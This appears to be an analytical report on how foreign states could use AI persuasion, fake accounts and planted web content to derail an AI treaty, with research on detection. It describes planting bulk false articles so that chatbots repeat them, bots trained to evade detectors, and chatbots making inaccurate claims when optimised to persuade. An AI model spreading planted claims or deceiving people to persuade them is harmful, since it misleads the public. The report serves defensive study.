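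Such a campaign could exploit distrust that many Americans already feel. America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of Americans, and 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Inspectors would not necessarily reassure them. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 21 per cent chose an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations.

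Public opinion of China is improving in the United States. In July, 57 per cent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation with China and 40 per cent favoured limiting its power (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). But 63 per cent of Republicans who identify with Trump's movement preferred to limit China's power, and Republican senators need their votes to win primaries.

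The precedent is the Zinoviev letter of 1924. That August, Britain's first Labour government signed treaties with the Soviet Union that Parliament still had to approve. Four days before the October election, the Daily Mail printed the letter, supposedly from Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the international communist organisation in Moscow. It urged British communists to campaign for the treaties and to prepare for revolution. Labour lost the election, and the new Conservative government refused to ratify the treaties.

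The letter was almost certainly a forgery. Gill Bennett, a Foreign Office historian, concluded in 1999 that anti-communist Russian émigrés had probably produced it, which would mean it was not a state's influence campaign. It also did not clearly cause Labour's defeat. Labour had already lost the vote in Parliament that brought on the election, and it won about a million more votes than the year before. But the forgery made the treaties harder to defend because it seemed to confirm what their opponents already believed about Moscow.

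### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has several AI proposals before it but no AI treaty. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in the publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Most likely line of attack |
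|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Fake comments once the regulator starts writing rules |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Pressure on the officials and experts who approve models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast AI improves | Turning it into a party issue |

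The SAFE AI Act looks the most vulnerable. It has only one Republican backer, so a campaign that drove that person away would leave it with only Democratic support. Its limits on the pace of AI would apply only to American companies, so opponents could object that China would overtake them. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, they would start in autumn 2028, just before a presidential election, and opponents could campaign on a promise to repeal it.

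Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a fourth measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. It is more vulnerable to the argument about China than the other bills, but a foreign campaign would gain little by attacking it because it is already unlikely to pass. According to a November article in Reason magazine, Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

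The first obstacles to all these proposals are domestic. They lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, could veto anything that passes. The bills would probably fail even if a foreign state that opposed them did nothing.

### China and the European Union

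In China, where approval depends on party leaders and officials, a foreign campaign's most promising routes are influencing those officials and persuading them that America will cheat. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run fake accounts on Chinese social media, and that the accounts spread stories about corruption and wasteful spending abroad. Former officials told Reuters that one aim was to make China's leaders paranoid, so they would waste resources hunting for intruders. The operation's effect is unknown. A similar operation could easily harm an AI agreement, because security officials who expect foreign plots will resist foreign inspectors and may suspect Chinese scientists who argue for admitting them.

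The European Union is vulnerable for the opposite reason, since many bodies may have to approve an agreement. The Council, where the national governments vote, can accept many treaties without unanimity. But the member states keep control of their national security, so an AI treaty that touched on it would probably also need approval in all 27 countries. A campaign could then focus on the country where support was weakest. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of 3.6 million people, held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada for two weeks, and no foreign campaign is known to have been involved.

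A Dutch referendum earlier that year had shown how a small part of the public can delay a treaty. Both houses of the Dutch parliament had approved an agreement between the EU and Ukraine, but activists collected enough signatures to force an advisory referendum. Some supporters of the agreement stayed at home, hoping turnout would fall short of the required 30 per cent. Turnout reached 32 per cent, and 61 per cent of voters rejected the agreement.

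Russia opposed the EU's association agreement with Ukraine, which Dutch voters rejected in a 2016 referendum. The New York Times later reported that several people who had presented themselves as Ukrainians while campaigning against it were Russians or came from Ukraine's separatist regions. Nobody has shown that Moscow directed them or that they changed the result, and many Dutch voters used the referendum to protest against the EU. The Dutch government ratified the agreement in 2017 after obtaining a declaration that it did not promise Ukraine EU membership or military aid.

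## What experiments show about AI persuasion

The best measurement of a covert campaign's effect on opinion predates generative AI. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that had appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. The same people answered questions in April and again shortly before the vote, so the researchers could check whether those who received more posts from the Internet Research Agency changed their views more than others did. They found no meaningful relationship between the posts and people's positions on eight policy issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes.

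This is largely because few people saw the posts. In the last month of the campaign, users received on average about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations. Most users received fewer than 4 Russian posts a day, because 10 per cent of users received 98 per cent of them. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so most of the material went to people who already leaned towards Donald Trump.

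Eady and colleagues could not rule out small effects. They observed users instead of assigning posts to them at random, and on most questions they could exclude only effects larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Their estimates for votes ranged from 1.15 points against Trump to 0.78 points in his favour, slightly more than the 0.77 points by which he won Wisconsin. They also studied only Twitter, so their results don't cover the emails that Russian intelligence officers stole from Democrats and leaked.

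AI could make influence campaigns more effective than past ones by making each message more persuasive or by getting it to more people. Nearly all the experiments test persuasiveness, because researchers can simply pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people. Reading plain text written by AI shifted participants' views on policies as divisive as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

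Talking with an AI model seems to persuade people more than reading a message it wrote. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than reading a 200-word message by the same model. For the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52 per cent.

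*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find this advantage. In its American experiments, neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British advantage was only about three points on the scale, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

The British experiments also varied the models, their training and their instructions. The table gives the average gain from each change, in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

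| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of the same model (GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Picking the reply that another model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. It can make a model much more persuasive and is much cheaper than building a bigger one, which matters for foreign campaigns. The researchers had a small open model write at least 12 replies each time and sent the one most likely to persuade. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A government that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need access to the best American models, and an American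 company cannot stop it by closing accounts.

Tailoring messages to individuals, which Hanhijärvi expects Chinese AI to do for China-linked campaigns, added less than a point with every method the researchers tried. The amount of information the chatbot supplied mattered most. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, it made more claims, but only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had started out opposed, but that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy was apparently a by-product, since telling a model to invent evidence made it less accurate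 but no more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Those experiments did not establish whether AI persuades better than the people a campaign could hire. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

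| Who tried to persuade | Average shift (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI won largely by volume, writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims. An operator who posed as a human and answered at a believable pace would lose most of the advantage in any single conversation, but could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

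AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Canvassers from a firm that had collected donations for Save the Children for seven years tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The effects largely faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

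### Voters and ballot questions

Opinions about a presidential candidate are harder to move than opinions about a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The chatbots shifted preferences between the candidates by two to three points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The largest shift, 3.9 points, was among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. Bailey and Torres (*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, 2025) put this shift at about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

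The effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, on which people probably had less settled views than on the presidential race. An AI treaty would at first be more like the ballot question, since few voters have thought about one. Voters would probably become harder to persuade once party leaders had taken sides.

Facts also made a chatbot more persuasive in Canada. When it argued for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, it raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7 percentage points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was 2.5 points. The chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims than the others, although the researchers had told all of them to stay truthful.

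About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to a statistical model of how each person's initial change carried over. When Lin and colleagues directly compared the groups after a month, the remaining difference in candidate preference was about the same size but not statistically significant. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which rarely happens in a covert campaign.

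### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not asked for a political argument. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

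For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers estimated how each approach would have affected a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. One open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument would have shifted it by 1 point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On a finer scale that combined three questions, covert argument had a detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

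The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home screen after five weeks. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Its arguments had about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation on the people who encountered them.

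Part of the remaining gap comes from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the previous 24 hours, those who encountered it changed their views about two fifths as much as people in the open conversation did. That comparison is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group.

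A more forceful chatbot would have been easier to notice. Users found even this restrained one slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it. In an experiment where ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that it was less persuasive to those who thought it politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026).

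The covert test exaggerates the effect in ordinary life in some ways, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. It understates the effect in other ways, because participants knew they were in a study, and a determined company could train the model to persuade instead of only adding an instruction. The test also fits only one kind of foreign campaign, in which a state controls a chatbot that people abroad already use. An operator without one has to start with fake accounts.

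### Why a conversation differs from a post

The conversations with debaters, canvassers and AI lasted a median of 14 minutes, during which the AI answered objections and made dozens of claims. A social media post usually gets a few seconds, makes one claim and competes with many others. A reader who doubts a post can scroll past it, whereas a chatbot can ask about the doubt and reply to it.

The participants were also paid to talk about politics, which few people otherwise choose to do with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, just before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 6 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. People who start such conversations also tend to be the most politically engaged, and their views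 are usually the hardest to change.

In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Users credited them with changing their minds more than 100 times. The forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented, and the researchers dropped their plan to publish. The experiment shows that a hidden AI can persuade people who have invited counterarguments. A covert operator could look for forums like this one, but most voters never visit them.

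### How far a campaign could shift opinion

An estimate of a campaign's effect has to combine persuasion with reach and fading:

**shift in opinion = share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts**

Suppose a campaign reaches 5 per cent of American adults, or about 13 million people. If they all use a chatbot that argues covertly for eight weeks, average opinion among all adults shifts by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 points before any fading. If each has one open conversation instead, it shifts by 0.05 × 21, or about 1 point. In the covert case, "reached" means using the chatbot, because the 1-point effect is an average that includes users who never encountered the argument.

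The table also accounts for the fading of persuasive effects. It uses the share of the effect that remained in two experiments, which was a third after a month in the American election experiment and 15 per cent after five to ten months in the British one.

| People reached | At once | After a month | After 5 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% use the covert chatbot | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5% have an open conversation | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
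| 50% have an open conversation | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Reach is the main constraint. No known covert campaign has held real conversations with close to 13 million people, and the Chinese-run accounts that OpenAI banned in June had almost no readers. In the imagined case of four senators who turn against an AI treaty, support among opposition voters in their states falls by 20 points. Even if conversations lowered support by 21 points among the voters reached, the campaign would have to talk to about 95 per cent of those states' opposition voters just before the vote.

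Because persuasive effects fade, timing matters. An operator who wants to block ratification needs to shift opinion only for the weeks around the vote, while one who wants to keep support for the treaty low for years would have to reach the same people repeatedly. A one-point shift at the right moment could also decide a close Senate election and so change who votes on the treaty.

These figures are rough because they assume that an AI treaty would be as easy to argue about as basic income, and that people who would never volunteer for a political conversation would respond like those who did. They also assume that supporters of a treaty do nothing, although they could use the same chatbots to cancel some of the shift. On the other hand, the formula leaves out anyone who hears the argument from a friend whom the chatbot persuaded.

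### Simulated crowds

Most experiments pair one person with one chatbot. The swarms that worry Schroeder and colleagues would instead surround a person with accounts that all seem to hold the same opinion. No published experiment appears to have measured how such a crowd would affect support for a policy.

Older research suggests that false signs of approval influence people. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They gave some of about 100,000 comments a single fake positive vote at the start, which raised those comments' final ratings by 25 per cent on average. Fake negative votes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. Approving of a comment is a much smaller step than changing one's mind about a treaty, but many small signals might make the treaty's supporters believe that they are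 in the minority and stop speaking up. Polls of people's private views could miss this effect.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, are the clearest sign that someone is building tools for AI influence operations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company appeared to be using generative AI for such operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. On a Lawfare podcast, DiResta and two Vanderbilt University researchers discussed GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates online personas. GoLaxy's public platform works with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). The company denied to the New York Times that it had done any work related to Hong Kong or elections.

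The documents describe what the system is supposed to do, and a company has reason to overstate what its product can do. They do not show how many real people saw the personas' posts. Like other fake accounts, the personas need a real audience. In January 2024, Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing liked least.

### Material planted for chatbots

An operator who lacks willing listeners could instead influence the chatbots that people already consult. Chatbots learn from web pages and often search the web before they answer, so false articles published in bulk may end up in their replies. A person who asks about an AI treaty may trust the answer, and the company that runs the chatbot might not know that false articles had influenced it.

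The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) notes that chatbots occasionally link to sites that belong to foreign information operations. Studies disagree about how often they repeat the content. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes millions of articles a year. The chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, who tested four chatbots later that year, found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. However, the difference may come mainly from the questions each group asked.

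Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots cite such sites mostly when reliable sources have written little on the subject. Treaties create subjects like that. A chatbot will find plenty of good sources on whether AI is dangerous, but perhaps almost none on whether a particular inspection clause would let foreign officials copy a company's code. If an operator published 200 pages on that question the day after negotiators released the text, the chatbot might have little else to draw on until journalists and lawyers had written about it.

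Velez and colleagues think that biased sources could have a larger effect than their covert instruction did. But a planted claim would reach only people who asked about the subject, and other sources in the same answer could contradict it. Nobody has measured how many people change their views after receiving an answer that contains a planted claim.

### Influence on a few key people

The experiments measure average effects on ordinary adults, most of whom took part online for pay, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could influence a particular senator, negotiator or scientist. Such a person already knows the subject, has advisers and hears arguments all day, so a long list of claims from a stranger would probably have less effect. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's advantage was only slightly smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue, at 5.4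 points compared with 7.0.

The weak results for tailored messages may not apply to campaigns aimed at individual officials. The researchers gave their models a person's age, politics and stated reasons for an opinion. An intelligence service might know about a senator's debts, friendships and private doubts, and could spend months on one approach. According to the New York Times, the GoLaxy documents included profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. The documents do not show that anyone used the profiles to approach the members. AI might help such campaigns most by researching each target and creating a convincing false identity, which the persuasion experiments did not test.

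### How state propagandists use AI

State propagandists have so far used AI mainly to do their existing work faster. According to Hanhijärvi, networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes cases from a threat report that Anthropic published in September. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to help write a doctrine for influence campaigns and organise the funeral of the Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to produce large numbers of articles.

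Drafting doctrine and planning a funeral are office work that officials in any ministry might give to a chatbot. The Moldovan case is closer to what proponents of the erosion view fear, because AI replaced the writers whose cost used to limit a campaign. OpenAI and Anthropic could read what their own users typed, but they could not see operators who ran open models on their own computers, and those operators may be more careful.

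Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied one propaganda site with ties to Russia that began using generative AI. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed survey participants articles from before and after the change, and the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Because the researchers chose what participants read, the survey could not show whether the additional articles reached more readers.

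Long conversations worked best in the experiments, but they are much harder to trace in real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that covert campaigns already use AI to exchange messages with the public. No published account appears to show how many people replied, how long they kept talking or whether they changed their minds.

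## How well campaigns can be detected and traced

Investigators see only fragments of most campaigns. They use four kinds of evidence: how accounts behave, the technical traces that operators leave, AI companies' records of what users typed, and human sources such as leaks and court cases. Behaviour can show that accounts are working together, but identifying who runs them usually requires one of the other three.

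### How accounts behave

Analysts look for accounts that do things unconnected people rarely do, such as posting the same sentence within seconds of each other. Much of this evidence is public, so outsiders can check it. But sincere people also act together. If an advocacy group emails its members a suggested message about an AI treaty, hundreds of accounts may post the same words that afternoon. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls it essential to distinguish deliberate coordination from spontaneous collective behaviour.

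The same text appearing in different messages used to be the easiest sign of a campaign to find. *TeleTwin* (2026), which concerns campaigns on the messaging app Telegram, points out that language models can reword or translate each message at no cost, which removes this sign.

The timing of posts may remain a useful clue for longer. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. The Russian accounts were about twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute, and more than three times as likely to go silent for over 72 hours. They were busiest in the early morning, American time, and seldom replied to anyone.

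The researchers trained software on these habits and scored how well it identified both groups, with 100 as a perfect score. It scored 94.9, compared with 91.2 for software that read the posts. Given only three actions per account, the two programs scored 91.4 and 74.2. But 18 of the 99 Russian accounts behaved much more like ordinary users than the rest did. All 99 came from a single 2010s campaign that Reddit had already exposed, and a new operator could study the published results and change its habits.

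### Technical traces

Companies keep records of every account they host, such as the internet address it logs in from, the phone number behind it and the card used to pay for its advertisements. Operators usually hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, but they make mistakes. In 2016 someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker, published emails stolen from the Democratic Party. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that he had once forgotten to switch on his VPN and logged in from a Moscow address.

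Technical traces can also mislead, and the Russian server that first held the stolen climate emails may be an example. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics put features of North Korean software into their own code, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Outsiders rarely see such traces. In November 2025 X began to show the country where each account is based, and several popular accounts that posed as American patriots were listed as based abroad. X warned that travel and VPNs could make the label wrong.

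### What AI companies can see

An AI company can read the instructions an operator gives its model, and these show intent more directly than the finished posts. OpenAI saw the users behind the posts about data centres ask for code to log in to several platforms automatically, and it matched the text and images they generated to posts on X.

This evidence leaves out operators who run open models on their own computers, and OpenAI had reported in February that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises such models. Outsiders also cannot read the prompts OpenAI describes, so they have to trust its summary.

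### Leaks, indictments and insiders

Human sources can reveal who gave the orders and who paid. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the Democratic Party emails. According to the indictment, someone using a server controlled by the officers' unit searched for several English phrases, including "worldwide known", a few hours before the phrases appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post.

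Court cases can also expose campaigns that software for finding suspicious accounts would miss because they use no fake accounts. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which paid well-known American commentators to make videos. Several of the commentators said they had been deceived about the money.

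Such evidence emerges slowly and depends on luck. No jury has tested the charges in either case because the defendants remained out of the courts' reach. Leaked documents may also be unreliable, since contractors such as GoLaxy have reason to exaggerate.

### From clues to a named culprit

Attribution has several steps, and investigators are often surer of one than of the next, which a headline blaming "China" does not show. For the data centre posts, OpenAI thought it likely that the operators were in China and that they worked for a private contractor, but it did not establish that any client had ordered the posts. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80 per cent chance that the operators were in China, an 80 per cent chance that they worked for a contractor if so, and a 50 per cent chance that a client ordered the posts if both are true. The chance that all three are true is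 then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32 per cent.

American intelligence agencies use standard terms to express such doubts. In their reports, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. They separately rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the election, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence.

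Companies share no such scale, and OpenAI did not give a probability for its "likely". One X account from the Tech and Tariffs cluster had posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had also used, but OpenAI said this overlap was not enough to establish a connection between the two.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates campaigns on a scale that its investigator Ben Nimmo published in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), when he headed investigations at Graphika. Nimmo reasoned that investigators usually cannot measure a change in opinion while a campaign is running, but they can watch its messages pass from one community to another. A campaign's rating can rise or fall as its messages spread or fade.

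| Category | How far the message has spread | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, and no further than the community where it began | 15,000 tweets in a few minutes against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | The pro-China network Spamouflage in 2019, whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
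| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media | An Iranian fake website whose story about Qatar Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | Trump's 2016 claim that Google hid bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The theft and release of the Democratic Party's emails, after which senior officials resigned |

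The scale measures a campaign's spread rather than its effect. The two rival protests that the Internet Research Agency organised in Houston in 2016 count as Category Six because the invitation to one encouraged people to bring guns. Yet fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim protest, about 60 came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo writes that without knowing what the organisers wanted, nobody can say whether they succeeded.

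View counts don't measure how much a campaign changed people's opinions. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen Facebook posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, but that total doesn't show how often each person saw them or whether anyone's opinion changed. Measuring an effect requires a study like the one by Eady and colleagues, which followed the opinions of people who received Russian tweets.

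*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that try to go viral but fails for those that build relationships with a few people or settle into a community. A campaign that spent a year befriending one senator's adviser would stay in Category One until the senator changed position, then jump to Category Six.

### Detecting AI-written text

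Commercial detectors now do well on long, ordinary text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent AI models, and neither made an error. The two agree less outside controlled tests. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran both on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. They disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled as AI-written and GPTZero as human-written.

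Error rates also depend on the threshold for flagging a text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted GPTZero's less certain and "mixed" authorship verdicts as detections. They could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed because nobody knew which applicants had used AI, and investigators of influence campaigns have the same problem.

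A detector tuned on one kind of text can fail on another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a free version of the detector Pangram to flag 1 per cent of human-written test texts. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published AI-written text. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the English pages and 28.5 per cent of the bilingual ones, possibly because of the pages' templates. It also caught only 36 per cent of AI-written text in other languages. Pangram's paid detector flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages but missed 29 per cent of the non-English AI text.

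Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, since asking who wrote so little text is hardly meaningful. Ordinary posts on X have at most 280. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested detection on posts of that length about 11 disputed subjects, such as climate change and the war in Ukraine. As a competent operator would, they also trained the AI models further on up to 2,000 real tweets, which cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. People wrote half the posts in each test, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

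| Who judged the posts | Accuracy on ordinary GPT-4o | Accuracy on GPT-4o after training on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| A detector trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The detector in the second row had an advantage that investigators would lack, because an operator would keep the retrained model private. Newer detectors, which Dawkins and colleagues did not test, may do better.

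Even a perfect detector of AI text would not identify foreign influence campaigns, because most people who publish such text are not hiding a foreign sponsor. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026. An honest opponent of a treaty who speaks English as a second language, for example, may well ask a chatbot for help with writing.

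### Detecting AI-run accounts

Published results for detecting AI-run accounts vary widely. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) reports 98.5 and 97.5 per cent accuracy on two standard collections of AI-run accounts. *MAG-Bot* (2026) reports 58 per cent for a single language model that received no training for the task, and 70 per cent for a team of models that examined each account's behaviour, language and background separately. The team caught 83 per cent of the bots, and 78 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots. But the figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test accounts were bots, so nearly three quarters of accounts flagged at random would also have been bots.

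High test scores may overstate how well a detector works. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that the usual benchmarks compare bots with randomly chosen users, who are easy to tell apart from bots. It recommends comparing bots with real people who post just as often, and testing on later events than those in the training data, since detectors often fail on later events.

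Bots can also learn to evade a detector. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 bots joined a small social network for five days. The software controlling them had been trained with rewards for gaining followers and swaying opinion, and penalties whenever a detector suspended an account. The 86 active human participants were poor at spotting the bots, scoring about 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Combining their reports with AI detectors' results worked better than using either alone.

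### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Even an accurate detector flags mostly genuine accounts when covert accounts are rare. If 1,000 of the 1,000,000 accounts discussing an AI treaty are covert, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones will flag 900 covert accounts and 9,990 genuine ones.

| | Covert accounts | Genuine accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
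| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts are covert, or about 8 per cent. The other 92 per cent belong to real people. Catching every covert account would barely raise the covert share, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of genuine accounts. For half of the flagged accounts to be covert, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.09 per cent of genuine accounts.

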